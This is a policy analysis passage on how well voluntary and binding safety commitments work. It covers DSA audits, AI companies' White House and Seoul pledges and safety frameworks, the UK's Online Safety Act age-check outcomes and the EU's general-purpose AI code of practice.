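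The formal audits have taken longer. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, they would first cover the disinformation code in the third cycle, for 2025–2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), Scott and Jahangir reported on 1 December that companies had begun publishing that year's documents but that some were still missing. They cautioned that the documents do not show whether platforms keep their users safe.

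Earlier DSA audits give some idea of what to expect. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first cycle. On the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Only X received any negative opinions on those duties, and auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases, all involving companies already under investigation. Across all DSA duties, KPMG (2026), an accounting firm, found that audit outcomes were steadily improving, although content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. This may be because companies improved or because they learned what auditors look for.

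Audits under the disinformation code could be more concrete than audits of the DSA's general duties, because the code's measures are more specific. But auditors check only the commitments a platform has made, so a company that dropped fact-checking in January 2025 cannot fail an audit for lacking it. Only the Commission can decide whether the company's other safeguards are an adequate substitute. The audits therefore matter less than how strictly the Commission uses the code as a benchmark.

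Officials have given mixed signs of how much importance they attach to the DSA's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. EU DisinfoLab noted in July 2026 that the code had not come up at the latest meeting of the European Board for Digital Services. Three months later, the French climate group QuotaClimat joined the code at the Commission's invitation, the first organisation specialising in climate information to do so (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

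A negative audit also has a limited effect on a company that disagrees with it. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and, for the second year in a row, found the company failing in its duty to protect minors.

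## Audits of AI companies' voluntary promises

AI developers made their main safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. No official body audits these promises, so academics, campaigners and journalists have checked them instead.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

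Red-teaming means trying to make a model do something harmful in order to find its weaknesses. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Subject | Key words | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Covers "all major public releases of new models within scope" | A major release that no outside expert has tested |
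| Sharing information on risks | "Work toward information sharing" | Hard to say, since almost any effort counts |
| Protecting model weights | Access only for "those whose job function requires it" | Staff with no need for the weights can copy them |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | Bounties or prizes for finding "unsafe behaviors" | No reward scheme covers the company's models |
| Labelling AI content | "Robust mechanisms" for audio and images | A new image generator that leaves no mark of origin |
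| Public reporting | "Publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" | A new model with no safety report |
| Research on social risks | "Empowering trust and safety teams" | Unclear |
| Society's greatest challenges | "Support research and development" | Unclear |

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models were never the most powerful had little to do. The September version widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out a larger gap. Companies promised to test their models, but the text did not explain how the results should affect the decision to release a model.

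Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

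Releasing a model above the company's own threshold would be a clear breach, but the company sets the threshold and judges whether the model has reached it. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. An outsider would therefore struggle to prove that a company had released a model it should have held back, although a missing framework is easy to detect.

### Sixteen companies and thirty tests

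Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all sixteen signatories. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The paper's text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83%, but their results on the individual tests add up to 80% and 73%.

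The test on insider threats illustrates the method. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements. Anthropic passed because it indicated in its safety policy that it had an insider risk programme. Meta failed because it had announced only that it intended to set one up. IBM and Nvidia sell related services to customers, but neither clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models.

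The sixteen companies earned eight of a possible 48 points for protecting model weights, an average of 17%, and eleven earned none. Four companies passed the test on storing weights securely, three passed the one on limiting access to them, and only Anthropic passed the third.

The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague. Companies could just as easily have disagreed about what they had promised.

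### Whether secrecy explains the low scores

A company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence scores zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. This limitation matters most for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

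However, at least one company passed each of the three security tests, which suggests that companies can confirm basic protections without revealing much. The low scores for bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are harder to excuse, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Cohere had an invitation-only scheme but published too little about it to earn a point.

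The scoring of bounties was also stricter than the promise. Under the promise, a company could either set up a new scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the scoring required both for full marks. If either is enough, half of the companies kept the promise and the other half showed no adequate evidence that they had. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. Secrecy is an even weaker excuse there, because a public education programme that researchers cannot find is unlikely to have educated many people.

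Some scores are probably too high. Companies whose models produce no audio or images automatically received all four points for labelling such content. Inflection scored 11 out of 30 (37%), but without those points it would have scored 7 out of 26 (27%). Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although the New Mexico case revealed that its own staff had found Instagram recommending teenagers to groomers.

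OpenAI's full marks for bug bounties are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues credited it with extending its scheme to problems with its models, citing a 2023 announcement. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that the scheme excluded such problems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. Without the point for including AI systems, OpenAI would have tied with Anthropic.

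### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories not listed were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

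METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contained conditions for halting its development. These counts may overstate compliance, because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, not how firm it was.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept.

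A young industry will do badly by the standards of nuclear power, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it combined the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. It would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors without any scientific advance, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

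These scores rate companies' written commitments. A company gets no credit for careful work that its framework omits, and its score doesn't fall if it ignores the framework.

### Two indices and their direction

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each area on the American scale, from A (4) to F (0).

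Earlier scores come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and from a winter edition, which added Alibaba.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
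| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The average score of the seven companies graded in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Only Meta improved between the last two editions. The declines among the highest-scoring companies are too small to mean much, because the experts choose their own weights and the institute added two indicators in 2026, on military use and major incidents. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much more.

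The index also partly measures agreement with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the statement and still test its models well.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, measures only how much companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and its use in society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to stricter indicators and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, rather than to companies disclosing less. IBM scored 95 in 2025, although it had scored only 53% on the White House commitments. The scores can differ this much because the index rewards disclosure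 about how IBM built its model, while the commitments also cover areas such as security and bug bounties.

### Late and missing safety reports

The promise of public reporting is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report accompanied a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short report on capabilities and safety tests. Google said the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

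None of these is an indisputable breach. The White House text set no deadline for reports, and OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1, which arguably put that model outside the commitment's scope. xAI never signed the White House commitments, although in Seoul it affirmed public reporting as good practice. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model. Google's explanation also creates a loophole, since a company can call a release experimental while large numbers of people use it.

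A company can publish a report on time even if it rushed the testing the report describes. Transformer cited a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The White House commitments required testing before release but set no minimum length or thoroughness.

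### What companies changed in their frameworks

Companies have expanded their frameworks while weakening some of their most demanding promises. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped setting thresholds for persuasion risks, arguing that its usage rules and other policies were a better way to handle them. It also allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, but promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

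In 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework to cover harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But Google had written that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless all the leading developers use them.

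Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed it to pause if it could not make a more dangerous model safe enough. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

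The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026. A company can earn a better grade for a long, detailed document while weakening its most important promise, so the grades are a poor guide to whether companies keep their original commitments.

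Anthropic's argument describes a real problem, in which all firms would benefit from restraint but any firm that acted alone would lose. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All of them wanted competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify, and none offered to stop first. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made its promise, because it already had competitors then. Either the company had underestimated how much it would lose by pausing, or the potential loss grew as the promise came closer to applying.

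Legal risk is another possible explanation. A California law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and the EU's code for general-purpose models requires signatories to have one. Developers therefore have a reason to write fuller frameworks but avoid firm promises in them. Platforms similarly cut their commitments before the disinformation code became auditable. The evidence that legal risk was the cause is weaker for AI developers, because they cited competition, and OpenAI changed its framework months before California passed its law.

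Stelling and colleagues found that companies did not always explain why they had weakened a commitment. This is itself a problem, because the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach only if they publish their reasons.

### What the promises achieved

METR's first comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 there were twelve, and most included capability thresholds, plans for securing model weights and a testing schedule. Anthropic maintains a public page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommended the page as a model for other companies.

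Legislators later made documents like the companies' voluntary frameworks compulsory. METR compared passages from company frameworks with the new rules and found close parallels. California's law requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The EU code calls for risk tiers based on what a model can do, as the company frameworks did, but adds that the tiers must be measurable. Regulation theorists would expect such borrowing. Companies could agree to the promises quickly and governments could then copy them, which supporters of voluntary measures had described as their main advantage.

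Companies may weaken their voluntary promises before governments finish copying them into binding rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Two years earlier, Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

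### Whether companies would have acted anyway

Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the White House commitments only once, after all of them had signed, and scored no other companies for comparison, so their results cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 42.5%, but Wang and colleagues thought the commitments probably fit the early signatories' existing business practices better. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, which those teams might use to delay a product.

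Signing the Seoul commitments does not reliably indicate good practice. Alibaba did not sign, but it scored higher in the 2026 safety index than xAI and Mistral, which did. The Future of Life Institute attributed Alibaba's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

There is better evidence that governments influenced two specific activities. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Companies have a commercial reason to test their own products, but less reason to let officials do so. They also could not have made this agreement without the institute, which the government had set up after the White House commitments. Even so, both companies may have hoped that cooperation would discourage stricter regulation.

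The Seoul deadline also seems to have affected when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, but Meta published its first about a week before the Paris summit. The deadline had less influence on what the frameworks said. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which left the company to decide how much security was practical.

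## What platforms changed when duties became enforceable

Platforms and AI developers could narrow their voluntary promises as enforcement approached. Under a statutory duty, a company can only comply, break the law or leave the market. Two British measures with known start dates allow before-and-after comparisons. The Children's Code took full effect in September 2021, and the main duties in the Online Safety Act followed in March and July 2025.

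### The Children's Code

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write a code on children's data. The resulting Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, came into force on 2 September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. Its 15 standards apply to any online service that children are likely to use, including services meant for adults. For example, services should give children high privacy settings by default and switch off location tracking. Courts and the ICO must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, which carries large fines, though breaching the code is not in itself unlawful.

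Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted the changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made to protect children between 2017 and early 2024. Wood, a former deputy Information Commissioner, searched the companies' websites and press coverage for announcements and recorded the date and type of each change. Wood counted each change separately, even when one press release announced several. Wood also wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed and why, but only eight replied, and they gave limited information.

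The four companies announced 128 changes, of which Meta made 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Announcements peaked at 42 in 2021, about three times the average rate for the rest of the period. Until 2020 the companies mostly added tools that children or parents had to switch on, such as parental controls. In 2021, 25 of the 42 changes altered a default setting or built in a permanent protection, which is what the code calls for. In July of that year, five weeks before the transition ended, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s.

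The companies rarely cited a law as the reason for their changes. Wood found only five references to legislation, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media. None mentioned the Children's Code, so the evidence linking it to the changes is their timing and nature. Companies faced other pressures in 2021. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. In May 2021, British ministers published a draft Online Safety Bill and 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plans for a children's version of Instagram. The code probably explains much of the move to safer defaults, but the count of changes can't be used to separate the code's effect from that of the other pressures.

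A change that a company made only in Britain would be stronger evidence, but companies often introduce such changes worldwide and do not always say where they apply. Wood recommended that companies disclose this. The count also gives a new default for millions of teenagers the same weight as a clearer privacy notice, and it omits changes that companies never announced. The research centre that commissioned the study also had an interest in the result. It is a joint venture between the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, whose chair, Beeban Kidron, had championed the code in Parliament.

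### Six years from White Paper to duties

The UK government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, then wrote statutory codes explaining how to comply. A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the corresponding duties, but it may comply in other ways. Duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, and duties to protect children followed on 25 July, more than six years after the White Paper.

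Britain's Parliament passed a requirement for age checks on pornography sites in 2017, and Pornhub's owner built an age-checking system to prepare for it. Ministers abandoned the requirement in October 2019 without bringing it into force. Pornhub did not introduce checks in Britain until July 2025, when the law required them.

In December 2020 the government published two interim codes of practice, on terrorist content and on child sexual exploitation and abuse. Both were voluntary, and companies did not have to report whether they followed them, so the codes' effect is very hard to judge. Companies' figures on the abuse material they find do not help much, because American law already required the largest platforms to report it and detection technology was improving at the same time.

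Binding rules for video-sharing platforms took effect in November 2020. They covered services under British jurisdiction, including TikTok, Snapchat and OnlyFans, but not YouTube or Instagram, which were among the platforms children used most but came under Irish jurisdiction. OnlyFans responded by introducing age verification for new British subscribers, but Ofcom found that smaller British adult sites still had weak checks. Ofcom later fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate information about parental controls, and the owner of OnlyFans £1.05 million for giving it inaccurate information about age checks.

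### Age checks and traffic after July 2025

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on the first months of the children's duties. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand data from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. The services completed about 3 million age checks in the first half of 2025 and more than 69 million in the second. Most offered to estimate a user's age from a picture of their face, and many could also match a face to an identity document. The 32 services were not a representative sample, but the law almost certainly caused most of the increase, because it was so large and came so close to the start of the duties.

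Of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain, 41 had age checks in August 2025 and 64 had them in June 2026. Ten more blocked British visitors, leaving 26 that still showed pornography without a check. The ten most popular sites all had checks, but they attracted only about a fifth of British visitors to adult sites. A quarter or fewer of the less visited sites that Ofcom examined had checks. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen since January 2026, because sites without them have become more popular.

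Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the duties began. Ofcom also compared 58 pornography sites whose use of age checks had not changed since July 2025. Visitor numbers fell sharply at sites that had introduced checks and remained broadly stable at those that had not. This comparison is better than the national total because both groups experienced the same season and news, but visitors can move from one group to the other. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

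Some of the apparent fall came from people using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, where the British checks do not apply. The traffic data do not include anyone who connected to a VPN before starting to browse. The estimated number of people using VPN apps each day in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the duties to 2.2 million in the latest figures. But some people probably did cut back. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks began.

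### Investigations, fines and withdrawals

By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of the sites had either added age checks or blocked British users. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the provider's site then added checks. According to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026), several sites dedicated to content harmful to children blocked the UK or added checks before a formal investigation, after Ofcom's compliance staff contacted them. This fits the theory that persuasion works better when a regulator can escalate.

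The fines have raised little money. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the services Ofcom had pursued were small and based overseas, and some had deliberately set up their companies in places where owners are hard to identify.

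Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income from Britain or block access to it, but only while the site is breaking its safety duties, not just because it hasn't paid a fine. A site can ignore a fine, block British visitors for a while and later reopen. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders against sites that could easily return and those that refuse to pay. Sites comply at a high rate after investigations even though few pay their fines, so they seem to respond to something other than the fine, perhaps the threat of losing access to Britain.

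Cost may explain why some services left. Among the services Ofcom studied, the median price of a check was about £0.06, and setting up a system usually cost tens of thousands of pounds. A large company can easily afford this, but small services and their trade bodies said such costs could drive small services to block British users. Free sites lose more money from losing visitors than from paying for checks, because they earn their money by showing advertisements to many people. Subscription sites have fewer customers to check and already have card details for many of them.

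Large companies have not yet tested Ofcom's powers in the same way. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Pornhub's age checks only in September, fourteen months after the children's duties began. *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, the 5Rights Foundation's summary of a follow-up to Wood's study covering 70 platforms, concluded that legislation was creating better norms but that weak enforcement had encouraged poor practice by large technology companies. The foundation campaigns for stricter rules, but the record of fines supports its point about enforcement.

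The illegal content duties, in force since March 2025, have produced less measurable evidence of change. Illegal hate speech and terrorist content was still appearing on social media at the end of that year, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of such content. Ofcom's chief executive said pressure from the regulator had brought significant improvements, particularly against grooming, according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*. These gains may be real, but nobody has published comparable figures for grooming before and after the duties took effect.

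### Whether children encountered less harm

An output is something a company installs or does, such as an age check. An outcome is a change in what happens to children. Ofcom collected figures on both:

| Measure | Type | Before July 2025 duties | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks completed by 32 services | Output | 3 million in six months | 69 million in six months |
| Children who met a check stronger than stating their age, among those asked to prove it | Output | 25% | 43% |
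| Online 15 to 17-year-olds who used a leading dating app in a month | Outcome | 12% | 12% |
| 11 to 17-year-olds who recalled harmful content in the past four weeks | Outcome | 70% | 73% |
| 11 to 17-year-olds upset or scared by something inappropriate online in that time | Outcome | 29% | 24% |

A dating service can install an age check that fails to keep children out. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample used facial age estimation, yet teenagers' use of the three most popular apps did not fall between May and December 2025. Several services lacked a "challenge age", which requires a second check for anyone who looks only slightly older than 18. Two did not test whether a live person was in front of the camera, so a child might have passed with a photograph of an adult. The services began correcting these weaknesses after Ofcom contacted them. The usage estimates come from only 193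 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so a modest rise or fall could have gone undetected.

The survey on harmful content asked children what they remembered seeing from a list that included pornography, self-harm, bullying and violence. The rise from 70% to 73% is too small to indicate that exposure increased, but there is no sign of the fall that the duties were meant to produce. Fewer children said something had upset or scared them, so the worst experiences may have become less common. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, found no significant change in the proportion of children exposed during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

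Other evidence is mixed. Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, told Ofcom that children were seeing slightly less of most kinds of harmful content but more pornography. Lai's review for the same charity, *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (2026), found some evidence of positive change. In Ofcom's research, 16% of children with social media profiles said they saw less upsetting or inappropriate content, and 11% could no longer use something they had used before.

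Age checks alone could not have changed most of what children see on social media. The Act requires highly effective checks only where a platform allows the most harmful kinds of content, such as pornography or the promotion of suicide. A platform that bans such content must find and remove it, and keep its recommendation system from showing it to children. CARE, a Christian campaign group, reported in *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) that 35% of the children who saw harmful content came across it while scrolling through their feeds, and that neither TikTok nor YouTube had committed to significant changes to reduce this.

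Some platforms also do not know which users are children. Four of the social media services Ofcom examined inferred users' ages mainly from their behaviour, a method Ofcom's guidance does not recognise as highly effective. For some services, the number of accounts treated as children's was consistently lower than Ofcom's estimate of how many children used the service, which could mean that they had missed many children. Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, which may explain part of the gap.

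The results for pornography are more encouraging. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom used software to track the browsing of a panel of 8 to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, but half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits to pornography sites lasted under 30 seconds. Five children had visited pornography sites both before and after the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using Pornhub alone to trying 25 sites. Five children are too few to represent the country, but their browsing shows how children can visit one site less after age checks begin and try others instead.

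### Displacement, privacy and lawful speech

Critics fear that age checks push people towards worse sites, which may host illegal or pirated material. The traffic figures partly support this, as do American studies that found users moving to sites without checks. Search engines make the move easy. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms, 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. The methods differed, so these figures can't be used to judge which search engine is safer.

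Ofcom replies that many children give up when they reach an age check, and that it prioritises investigating sites without age checks that are growing. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make these sites harder to find. The evidence on VPNs is also somewhat reassuring. A quarter of 11 to 17-year-olds said they had used one in the previous six months, but only 5% said they had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may not admit this to a researcher, so the true figure could be higher.

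The privacy objection to age checks concerns adults as well as children, because everyone has to prove their age. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages, which may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 people. The breach shows that the weak point may be the appeals process rather than the original check. Regulators respond to the privacy objection that data protection law applies in full and that a check need not involve storing documents. Two social media services told Ofcom that they analysed faces only on the user's device, and several pornography services received only a pass or fail result from the company that ran their checks. These designs reduce the risk, but users can't easily confirm that a site has adopted one.

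Over-blocking is harder to measure. The Act requires platforms to have particular regard to freedom of expression, and it does not require them to remove lawful pornography for adults. But an adult who refuses to prove their age loses access to it on sites that comply. A cautious platform may also hide too much from teenagers, such as help for people who have harmed themselves. Slaughter and May reported that Ofcom was concerned about "over moderation" making harmless content inaccessible to children, and planned to raise it with the companies. Ofcom's figures do not show how often this happens. The 11% of children who lost access to something may include some who lost harmful material and some who lost useful material.

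### Other explanations for the before-and-after results

The law's effect is hard to isolate in these surveys. Ofcom questioned children in March and April 2025 and again in November and December, so the results may partly reflect the time of year. News coverage and school lessons about the Act may also have made children more likely to recognise and remember harmful content, so they could report seeing as much of it as before even if they saw less.

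Companies that acted early create the opposite problem from those that waited. Meta introduced Teen Accounts six months before the first survey. If the coming duties encouraged that change, its benefits are already in the "before" figure, and the comparison understates the law's effect. If the American states' lawsuit against Meta caused it, the change was not an effect of the law. Wood's count of announcements is similarly ambiguous, because companies often change their products before an expected law takes effect.

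A stronger study would compare British children with children in a similar country without such duties, using the same questions over the same months. If exposure rose there but stayed level in Britain, the Act might have prevented an increase that a British survey alone could not detect. Better access to platforms' data would also make researchers less reliant on children's memories. In 2024, Wood asked the government to make companies give child safety researchers such access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms.

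Researchers have little time left to measure the effect of the July 2025 duties alone. In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, which it expects to do from spring 2027. After that, any fall in children's exposure could come from the ban, the existing duties or both.

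## EU rules for AI models before and after enforcement began

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models had legal duties from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the most detailed guide to these duties was the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom could enforce the main duties in the Online Safety Act as soon as they took effect.

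### Drafting the Code

The Act states the duties in general terms. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

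The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, organised the drafting of the code of practice. The process began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Thirteen independent experts then led four working groups and produced three drafts, and about 1,000 participants could comment on them. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

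Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that the large developers had separate workshops with the drafters while most other participants had less access. Companies have a reason to influence a voluntary code that will define what a law requires of them. But the developers did not get everything they wanted, since some refused to sign all or part of the final code.

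The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, a company promises to respect machine-readable instructions from website owners who do not want their work copied, and to deal with complaints from rights holders.

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and assess at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They then report to the AI Office on each model. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria. This is close to what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. The main difference is that a regulator now sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

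Some of the code's wording was still unclear after enforcement began. Commitment 8 concerns who within a company is responsible for risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which focuses on the measure where "the need for clarification is greatest". That measure requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Assurance usually involves internal audit, a weak point in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed.

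### Who signed, and what signing does

By the time the duties began, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

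Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code, because the duties apply to every provider. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, which reduces their legal uncertainty. Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate, as does xAI on transparency and copyright. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the Code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information. A signatory that breaks the Act is still liable, but the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount of any fine.

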